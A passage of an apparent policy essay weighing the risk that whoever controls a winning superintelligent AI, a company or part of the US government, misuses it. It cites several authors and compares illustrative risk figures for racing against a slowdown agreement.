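The 5% chance of misuse in the example is based on the assumption that elected governments, courts and voters would still limit whoever controlled the winning AI. But a company would probably build the AI, and its executives or one part of the American government might control it.

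Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI strong enough to defeat every foreign army would also give its owners a decisive advantage over everyone else at home, making a coup far easier. A race increases this risk because developers work quickly and in secret, which leaves the public little chance to decide who should control the AI. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States.

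Aschenbrenner defends democracy on the grounds that nobody knows which values are right, so people should trust systems that can correct their mistakes. This is a good reason to prefer a democracy to a dictatorship, but it applies only while voters and courts can still overrule the people who control the AI.

Amodei shares some of this worry. In June he wrote that AI may soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He proposed that courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons, and that the United States ban the use of these weapons against Americans and stop its agencies from buying personal data in bulk to avoid privacy law. For companies, he recommended more separation of power, and gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example. Karpf thinks that executives like Amodei already have too much power over AI, and that the current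 race among a few lightly regulated companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

If the chance of grave misuse after a democratic victory is 15% instead of 5%, the total risk in the first example rises from 32% to 38% with racing and from 29% to 33% with the slowdown. Doubts about whether the democratic side would misuse AI therefore strengthen the case for an agreement. But in the example where control is easier, racing remains the better choice until the chance of misuse by the democratic side reaches about 33%, close to the rival's 40%. Limits on what companies and governments may do with AI would lower the risk in either case, and a democracy can adopt them without waiting for China.
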